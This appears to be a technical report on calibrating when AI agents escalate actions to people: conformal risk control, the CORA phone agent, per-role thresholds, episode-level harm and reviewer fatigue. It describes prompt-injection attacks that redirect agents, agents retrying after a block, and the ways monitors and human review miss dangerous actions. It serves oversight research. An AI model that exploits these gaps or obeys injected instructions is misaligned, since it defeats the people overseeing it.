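*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses calibration to decide when a language model should ask a person. The model lists possible next steps for a robot, and a calibrated threshold removes the unlikely ones. If one step remains, the robot takes it. If several remain, perhaps because someone asked for "the bowl" and there are two bowls on the table, the robot asks. Calibration sets how often the right step is among those that remain, and this determines how many questions the robot asks.

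### Harm per proposed action or per executed action

The rule above divides by all *proposed* actions, including those the agent escalates. This suits the method because raising the threshold can only add harmful executions, and the proof relies on this property, called monotonicity.

Most people would rather know what share of *executed* actions is harmful. In the example, that share is 9 out of 440, or 2.05%, which is slightly over the limit. The share is also not monotone in the threshold. If 3 of the 100 lowest-scoring actions are harmful, and a higher threshold adds 200 more actions of which 1 is harmful, the share falls from 3% to 1.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss is not monotone, the basic rule can exceed its limit by almost any amount, because it may select a threshold that looked safe in the labelled data only by chance.

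A weaker guarantee is still possible. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies a classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low, and bounds the error rate among the answers it does give. The bound exceeds the limit α by

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

Here *K* is the most places the threshold moves on the ranked list of scores when the program leaves out any one example. With 500 examples and a 2% limit, an average *K* of 1 adds 0.4 percentage points, and an average of 5 doubles the limit by adding 2 points. *K* should be small if the score ranks actions well. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a related bound for a finite list of thresholds. The excess in that bound shrinks as the data grow but cannot in general be eliminated.

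Keeping the monotone version and converting the result is often simpler. Harm per executed action is harm per proposed action divided by the share of actions executed. If the agent escalates 12% of its actions, a limit of 2% harm per proposed action allows about 2.3% of executed actions to be harmful. If it escalates half, the same limit allows 4%.

### Fixing one rate lets the other float

A threshold is a single number, so designers can use it to fix the harm rate or the escalation rate, but not both. Conformal risk control fixes the harm rate, and the number of requests then depends on the agent and the score. The quantile rule in ThriftyDAgger does the opposite. The table continues the example of 500 actions, 30 of them harmful, and adds a second score that ranks actions better:

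| Actions escalated | Harmful executions, current score | Harmful executions, better score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (3%) | 20 (4.0%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| 30 (6%) | 15 (3.0%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| 60 (12%) | 9 (1.8%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| 150 (30%) | 3 (0.6%) | 0 |

Changing the threshold only moves the system up or down within one column. The better score reduces harm at every escalation rate and meets the 2% limit with half as many requests.

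Even a perfect score can't meet the harm limit if the agent may escalate too few actions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, published in June, gives the general rule for language models that may decline to answer. In terms of escalation, it is

$$\text{escalation rate} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where μ is the harm rate without any escalation and α is the limit on harm among executed actions. The proof supposes the most favourable case, in which every escalated action would have been harmful. With μ = 6% and α = 2%, the agent has to escalate at least 4.1% of its actions, however good its score and however much data the designers have.

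Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At strict targets, the best of three statistical bounds certified a threshold in only 80 of them, mainly because the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed. On one name-extraction dataset, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%, so a 10% target would require it to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. These were not agent tasks, but the inequality that gives this minimum holds for any system that either acts or escalates to a person. Designers should therefore measure the model's error rate, μ, before they calibrate a threshold, and check that the reviewers can handle the minimum escalation rate.

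### CORA for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A risk model scores each proposed action against the screen, the recent history and the user's original request. CORA freezes that request and treats text on the screen only as evidence, so that a pop-up with false instructions can't redefine the task. Actions that score at or below the threshold go ahead. For the rest, a second model called the Diagnostician recommends aborting, asking the user or having the agent reconsider.

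Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed steps. They tested a 5% limit on 1,075 held-out steps, first without the Diagnostician's decisions:

| Threshold | Steps executed | Harmful executions, as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 89.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 90.0% | 2.4% |

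The calibrated threshold stopped the fewest steps and stayed within the limit. Conformal risk control normally uses nearly the whole limit, but here it used only half. The calibration steps may have been more dangerous than the test steps, or many steps may have had the same score.

Freezing the request made the score much better. At a threshold of 0.7, harm was 1.3% with the request frozen and 5.6% without freezing. Without freezing, calibration also lowered the threshold to 0.378 to stay within the limit.

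With the Diagnostician's decisions included, the system executed 93.3% of steps at the calibrated threshold, but harm rose to 5.67%, above the 5% limit. If both measurements cover the same 1,075 steps, the Diagnostician released 36 steps that the threshold had stopped, and 35 of them were harmful. The guarantee covers only actions that pass the threshold, so anything that can release a stopped action afterwards, including a person who taps "allow", needs its own test.

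Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. On the harmful tasks, 4.4% of steps under CORA were harmful executions, compared with 3.6% for the unprotected AutoGLM agent. CORA executed 80% of steps and AutoGLM executed 44%, so CORA's rate of harm per executed step was lower. The paper calls the 80% a "goal achievement rate", but its appendix defines this as the share of steps executed, which doesn't show whether users got what they wanted. The result on harmless tasks is more encouraging, since the Diagnostician examined only 0.4% of those steps.

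### How an average can hide a dangerous class

An average violation rate can stay within its limit while one kind of action has almost no protection. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to send an email or make a payment. Text from a web page may properly influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. Recipients, payment accounts and similar fields, which the paper calls targets, made up about 12% of all fields in its data. If every violation falls on a target, a 1% limit across all fields allows about 8% of targets (1%/0.12) to be wrong.

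This happened on InjecAgent, a benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in the text that agents read. A single threshold with a 10% limit on violations had an overall violation rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every target that the attackers had changed.

Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each role, such as target, credential, command or content. They compared this with other defences on recorded runs of six language models. When a defence flagged a field, they either rejected the whole call or replaced the field with a trusted value:

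| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, call rejected | Tasks completed, value replaced | Harmless fields stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One calibrated threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One threshold per role | 0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Complete protection in this test substantially reduced the agents' success, especially where no trusted value was available. The agents could not try something else after a block, so their success in real use may differ.

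Separate thresholds also need more data, because each role needs enough labelled fields of its own. Targets had between 145 and 531 labelled fields per model, enough to certify a 1% limit. Credentials had at most 22, and the lowest limit the method could certify for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands to get a 1% certificate, but it covers only the group's average, so pooling brings back a milder form of the original problem.

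Calibration can make even a bad score safe, but only if the system intervenes nearly all the time. A better score reduced interventions here as well. When attackers disguised their text, the system stopped or changed 84% of harmless fields using a score that matched exact text, and 64% using one that compared short runs of characters. Violations stayed within the limit with both scores.

### Harm built from harmless steps

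Some harm comes from a sequence of actions rather than from any single one. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Someone who labels each action separately may judge all three harmless.

Correct labels would not solve the problem. If every run has 50 steps and ends with one leak, the harm rate per step is 2% and every run is a disaster. Yu and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole runs, which they call episodes:

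1. They define the harmful events in advance, such as private data reaching an outside address.
2. For each threshold, a program replays every recorded episode up to the first action whose score is too high. The agent would stop there and hand over to a person.
3. The program counts an episode as harmful if any of these events had happened by then.
4. It applies the same formula as before, but *n* is now the number of episodes and *k* the number of harmful ones.

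A higher threshold can only let an episode run longer, so the number of harmful episodes never falls as the threshold rises. Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable. This is a big improvement over treating each step as a separate example, but it requires more labelled data because each episode counts as only one example. If our 500 labelled actions came from 50 episodes of ten steps each, a 2% limit on harmful episodes would require a threshold that allows no harm in any of the 50.

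Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile instructions try to redirect an agent from its task. They recorded 984 episodes for each of two 14-billion-parameter models and split them into calibration and test halves 200 times. A threshold calibrated on the harm rate per step kept that rate within its limit, but the share of harmful episodes exceeded the limit. In three of the four settings they report, this share was the same as with no protection (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). Thresholds calibrated on episodes kept the average share of harmful episodes within the limit, but at strict limits they stopped almost every episode.

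The "G" in G-CARB stands for a graph that traces which earlier records could have led to the proposed action. The score uses only those records, which are about half of the total at limits of 5% and 10%. Agents completed more tasks this way than when the score used the full history, but a random selection of the same size did about as well. The score rises when private data appears anywhere in its input, so a shorter input leads to fewer needless stops regardless of which records it contains. The graph was clearly useful only in artificial examples that Yu and colleagues designed to require it.

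Replay also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't change before the first stop and that the episode ends there. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex both let the agent try another approach after a block. To calibrate systems like these, designers would need recordings of what the agent does after being blocked.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from an old one

When a company replaces its agent with a newer version, it has plenty of records of how the old one behaved and few or none for the new one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, use the old records to decide how much of the new behaviour to allow. The old policy π₀ plays the part of the fallback, and the new policy π is the untested learned policy. The system acts according to a mixture:

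$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The cap β limits how far the new policy can raise the probability of any action *a* in situation *x*. For example, take three possible actions, the last of which the old policy almost never chose:

| Policy | Action A | Action B | Action C |
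|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Mixture, β = 2 | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| Mixture, β = 10 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| New | 20% | 30% | 50% |

To choose β, the program starts with a very low value, at which the mixture is the old policy, and raises it step by step. At each value, it estimates the mixture's violation rate from the old records, giving more weight to actions that the mixture would take more often than the old policy did. At β = 10, for instance, each record of action C counts about 17 times as much as it did under the old policy. The program adds a worst-case term for the next, unseen action and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit α.

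Unlike an ordinary switching rule, this method does not require a person or fallback to take over at a particular step. The program draws an action from one of the policies, accepts it with the appropriate probability, and draws again if it rejects the action. Being cautious therefore uses computing time instead of a reviewer's time.

With violations counted as 0 or 1, the guaranteed limit is α + max(α, 1 − α)ε, where ε measures the relative change in β if one record were different. With α = 2% and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed limit rises to 6.9%. The exact weights are also too slow to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

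Prinster and colleagues tested the mixture on choosing data for a prediction model and on designing sequences that imitate biological molecules. In the first task, it kept violations at the 20% target while the model's predictions improved. In the second, over 80% of the new policy's sequences were soon unusable without the cap. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. A third experiment, on medical answers, tested only their extension of conformal risk control to non-monotone losses.

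None of these experiments involved an agent that uses tools, and a 60% limit is far from acceptable for deleting files. The method also needs the probability of each action under both policies, which a company may not be able to get for a model it rents. It still seems a promising way to introduce a new version of an agent gradually, if the old version was safe enough.

### When the labelled actions stop being typical

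All these methods assume that future actions resemble the labelled ones, but an agent calibrated on email may start handling payments. Rahman and colleagues give a standard bound for such changes: if no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, the harm rate can rise by at most 5 points. A threshold calibrated to keep the harm rate at or below 2% then guarantees only that it stays at or below 7%. CORA can give more weight to labelled actions from apps that have become more common, which corrects for a change in the mix of apps but not for new dangers within an app.

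Kotte tested larger changes by calibrating the threshold on one dataset and applying it to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each outcome also missed it in 14, although this did help when the change was gradual. A stricter monitor with access to every outcome correctly certified none of the 16. Few agents could have such a monitor, because an error such as a missing file may go unnoticed for weeks.

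Attackers are a harder problem because they look for whatever the score misses. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attackers' exact wording from the text that the score relied on, the violation rate under a single threshold set beforehand averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate back within the limit, but the system then stopped or changed most harmless fields.

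The share of actions that are attacks also matters. If 10% of the labelled actions are attacks, a 2% limit on the harm rate across all actions allows one attack in five to succeed. If attacks later make up half of all actions, the harm rate rises to 10% even if the attackers are no more skilled. Calibrating only on attacks avoids this by limiting the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are, but it doesn't help against new kinds of attack.

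Harm is hard to label, and even small labelling errors matter when harmful actions are rare. If the labellers overlook a quarter of the harmful actions at random, the threshold lets through 12 harmful actions rather than the 9 they counted, and the harm rate is 2.4%. The opposite error can be more disruptive. If they wrongly label 2% of the 470 harmless actions as harmful, they add about 9 false entries, most with low scores. These use up the whole allowance, so the threshold has to drop until the agent escalates a large part of its ordinary work.

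Automated labels can also be biased. The model that judged CORA's results had instructions to label most kinds of doubtful action harmless, so it probably undercounted harm. Before calibrating, designers should have two people label the same sample independently. If they disagree on 5% of the actions, the labels are too inconsistent for a 2% limit on harm to mean much.

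## How many requests a human reviewer can judge well

The calibration methods above count a harmful action as stopped once it waits for a person. That is true only if the person then refuses it. A human reviewer is therefore a fallback like any other, except that the reviewer's reliability depends on how often the agent asks. The share of danger that escalation stops is

$$\text{danger stopped} = e \times r$$

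where *e* is the share of dangerous actions that the agent escalates and *r* is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of those that the reviewer refuses.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and compare two switching rules:

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actions escalated | 300 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 9 | 7 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 14% | 60% |
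| Dangerous actions stopped | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Dangerous actions the reviewer approves | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Dangerous actions never escalated | 1 | 3 |

The narrow rule stops over three times as many dangerous actions as the broad rule, even though it fails to flag three times as many. The 14% catch rate comes from an experiment described below. The 60% rate is an assumption, but the narrow rule stops more dangerous actions as long as its reviewer catches more than 18% of the ones it flags. Neither result is good, because even the narrow rule lets through almost six of the ten dangerous actions.

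### Anthropic's data on approvals

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users rejected 3% of permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 7% for permission requests.

A low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects 1%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

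Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per tester, partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

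Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A person who reviews the commands the classifier allows may therefore add very little, because both tend to miss the same ones.

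The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and the drop may not be entirely due to fatigue. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth request, that explains part of the drop.

Anthropic sells the system it tested, and the experiment put people at a disadvantage. The testers had no project of their own to protect and no private knowledge of what the owner of the project they were reviewing wanted. A user who knows about a colleague's unfinished branch can catch a deletion that looks routine to others. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and careful.

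Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from people who choose auto mode.

Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear.

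### Independent experiments

Catch rates were much higher in two experiments by researchers with no product to sell. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer needs to know where the file came from. Some volunteers saw only a short description of the action, while others also saw the user's instructions and the history.

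Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action, while another judged only the ten that a model referred to them, including all seven that overreached.

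| Experiment | Requests per person | Share that were dangerous or overreaching | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, over 50 for some | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 12 | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, history and combined effect | 12 | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, every action | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| Yan, after filtering by a model | 10 | 70% | 54% |

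The catch rate was far lower where danger was rare and sessions could be long. But the people, tasks and definitions of danger all differed, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to load.

Yan's comparison is a cleaner test of load, and it found no benefit from fewer requests. People with ten requests spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for people with 18, but they blocked no more overreach. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and received about 11 requests each. This group approved 67% of the overreaching actions they had to judge, compared with 40% for the group that judged everything. That difference is less certain because Yan assigned some of the third group separately and not at random.

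This is evidence that fewer requests don't automatically lead to better decisions. However, participants spent only about two minutes making decisions, which is too short to tire anyone. Some of the overreach was also welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked the assistant to do this, but few people would mind, and over 80% of each group allowed it.

For longer periods, the best data come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

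The agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to write fewer comments. But reviewers who find fewer problems also have less to comment on, which weakens this argument. Without an independent measure of the code's quality, the data can't show which explanation is right.

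Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may review its actions less carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often. Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, although a survey can't show what caused the difference.

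### Why reviewers miss dangerous requests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. They had few decisions to make, so a light workload doesn't prevent this error.

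Alarm fatigue comes from too many warnings, especially false ones. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) summarises older findings that people become less vigilant during long periods of monitoring and respond less to alarms after repeated false positives. In the example at the start of this section, 97% of the broad rule's requests are false alarms, compared with 65% of the narrow rule's.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this prevalence effect, which occurs, for example, when people look for abnormal blood cells. Shared errors limit the benefit of adding reviewers, who all see the same low rate and tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each catch 14% of targets would together catch 26% if their errors were independent, but only 14% if they missed the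 same cases.

These causes need different remedies. Shorter sessions reduce tiredness and a better risk score reduces false alarms, but neither does much about excessive trust in the agent.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when tiredness is the main problem. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first *C* requests, and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%:

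$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far. With *C* = 25, reliability is 50% at the 50th request and reaches its minimum at the 65th. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a language model had scored for risk:

| Requests before reliability falls | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
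|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was always worse than escalating less. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. The best escalation rates are also too high to use elsewhere, because two thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking. When only 1% of actions are dangerous, the best rate is probably much lower.

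### Approval by routine

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewing agents makes people worse at reviewing them. Users have to judge each step but also want the task finished, so they start approving steps to keep the work moving. The agent also does the work that used to maintain their skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. The more a system automates, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

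They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training will favour such plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. A tool therefore shouldn't treat 50 clicks on "allow" as permission to stop asking.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies to use together:

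- **Friction.** The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what assumption the approval depends on.
- **Planted errors.** The organisation adds known errors to the agent's work. If a reviewer misses them, the reviewer takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.
- **Limits on working time.** Reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
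- **Separate roles.** The reviewer doesn't benefit from the approval, and the employer rewards careful review instead of volume.
- **Practice.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

The paper is a position paper and doesn't test these measures together. Friction also uses up the attention it is supposed to protect. A 20-second question for each request adds 100 minutes to the broad rule's 300 requests but less than 7 minutes to the narrow rule's 20, so it is practical only if there are already few requests.

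A reviewer who is independent of the user is better at judging harm than consent. The reviewer can recognise that deleting a database is dangerous, but only the user knows whether they meant "old branches" to include the ones on the server. Consent questions should go to the user, and an independent reviewer should also check the most harmful actions.

The argument about skill also conflicts with the case for fewer requests, because a reviewer who rarely decides anything gets little practice. Airline pilots have the same problem, and The Straits Times notes that they sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills. Planted errors can give reviewers similar practice without putting anyone in real danger.

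### Building a budget for attention

The simplest limit on requests is time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states it as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where *V* is the number of requests in a period, *L* the time that a proper review takes, and *C* the reviewer time available. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 39 seconds with a full history of the agent's actions. At that speed, the broad rule's 300 requests take over three hours and the narrow rule's 20 take 13 minutes. This gives only an upper limit, because a reviewer can have time left but no concentration.

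Better information helps reviewers catch more unsafe requests but slows each review. With the short description, volunteers took 16 seconds per request and caught 45% of unsafe requests. With an interface that linked the history to the action's combined effect, they took 33 seconds and caught 76%. In half an hour, a reviewer could judge about 110 requests with the short description or 54 with the linked interface. If every request were equally likely to be unsafe, reviewers using the short description would catch about a fifth more unsafe requests per minute. But a good risk score puts most of the unsafe requests near the top of the list, so it is usually better to review the top 54 with the linked interface.

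Volunteers approved fewer harmless requests with the better interface than with the short description (86% versus 92%). When the danger depended on several linked steps, they missed as many violations with the better interface as with a plain chronological log, approving 7 of 30 with each. The interface's overall advantage over the log was uncertain.

An agent can ask users to approve a whole plan instead of making many small requests, and users evidently do push back on plans. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan should therefore not authorize later commands that go beyond it.

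The next step is to measure the catch rate at several loads. Designers can assign each reviewer a different number of requests on different days, in random order, and plant dangerous cases among them. The program must never execute a planted action, even if the reviewer approves it. The results might look like these invented figures for 1,000 actions a day:

| Requests per day | Dangerous actions among them | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped |
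|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 65% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 7 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 50 | 8 | 45% | 3.6 |
| 300 | 9 | 14% | 1.3 |

The budget here should be about 20 requests a day. Raising it to 50 would send the reviewer one more dangerous action, but would help only if the reviewer's catch rate stayed above 52.5%.

Measuring these rates takes many planted cases. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could easily be from 39% to 78%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. If one request in 20 is a planted case and each reviewer gets 20 requests a day, ten reviewers need ten working days to judge 100 planted cases at that load.

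Planted cases also change the catch rate they are meant to measure. If 3% of real requests are dangerous, planting another 5% more than doubles the rate reviewers see, and the prevalence effect suggests that they will then catch a larger share. This helps while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate no longer applies once it stops. The planted cases also have to be as subtle as real ones, since reviewers who catch every command to erase the disk may still approve the wrong Bitcoin address.

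Designers should also count refusals of harmless requests, because reviewers who know their employer is testing them may refuse too often. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff. Reporting results for the whole team would reduce that risk.

Finally, the budget needs rechecking whenever the agent changes, because accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

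### Surges and unanswered requests

If requests arrive independently at an average of 20 a day, more than 30 will arrive on about 1.3% of days, or three working days a year. Surges will be more frequent in practice, because one broken server can cause dozens of requests at once.

Spare capacity also keeps waiting times short. In a standard model with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is as long as one review when the reviewer is busy half the time, and as long as nine reviews when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. If reviews average 40 seconds, the wait grows from 40 seconds to 6 minutes. A team that plans to keep its reviewers fully occupied will have a growing queue and, probably, hasty approvals.

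When a surge of requests exceeds the reserve review capacity, the agent should do less so that the reviewer doesn't have to approve faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver when there are too many escalations. Narrowing is usually better, because a second approver doubles the review work when reviewers are already short of time. For example, the agent could continue to read and draft but stop sending and deleting until the queue clears.

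*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before anything visibly fails. A queue that clears quickly could mean that reviewers are efficient or that they have stopped reading. If review times fall and reviewers also catch a smaller share of planted cases, that indicates they have stopped reading.

Designers also need a rule for when nobody answers. Silence should never count as approval, but as the database and password examples showed, waiting can do harm too. A workable rule has four parts:

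1. Each type of action has a deadline based on how quickly delay becomes harmful. It might be a day for deleting an old database and two minutes for revoking a leaked password.
2. If the first reviewer misses the deadline, the request goes to a named substitute.
3. If the substitute doesn't answer either, the program takes a default action that the owner chose in advance, such as keeping the old database or revoking the password.
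4. The program records the request as unanswered, and the agent continues only with work that doesn't depend on it.

If more than a few requests end in the default action, the budget is too large for the people available. The team should then reduce the agent's scope or add reviewers.

### Review that rarely changes the outcome

A low catch rate is a good reason to redesign a review step, but not always to remove it. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an employee of the database company MongoDB, argues that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. The article also cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, so the bank should at least know what each checkpoint is for.

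Reviews also produce labelled examples. A reviewer who checks a random sample of executed actions may rarely find harm, but designers need those labels to calibrate the threshold and find out what the switching rule misses. Nobody is waiting for a decision on these actions, so this work can be done later and should have its own allowance of time.

The law may also require oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, intervene, and override or reverse a decision.

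Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. An ordinary coding agent is usually not a high-risk system. For high-risk systems, hundreds of reflexive approvals a day would be a poor way to comply, because the Act requires *effective* oversight and specifically mentions automation bias.

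Recording each approval against a named person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, shows who approved a harmful action. But The Straits Times describes how the person who signs can become a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who takes the blame when a complex system fails. It is unfair to blame a reviewer for approving the 250th request of the day when the employer knew that reviewers catch 14% of dangerous requests. A named reviewer should have enough time and information to judge the request, and the authority to refuse it. Reviews that the law or an auditor requires also use up attention, so they should count towards the same daily limit.
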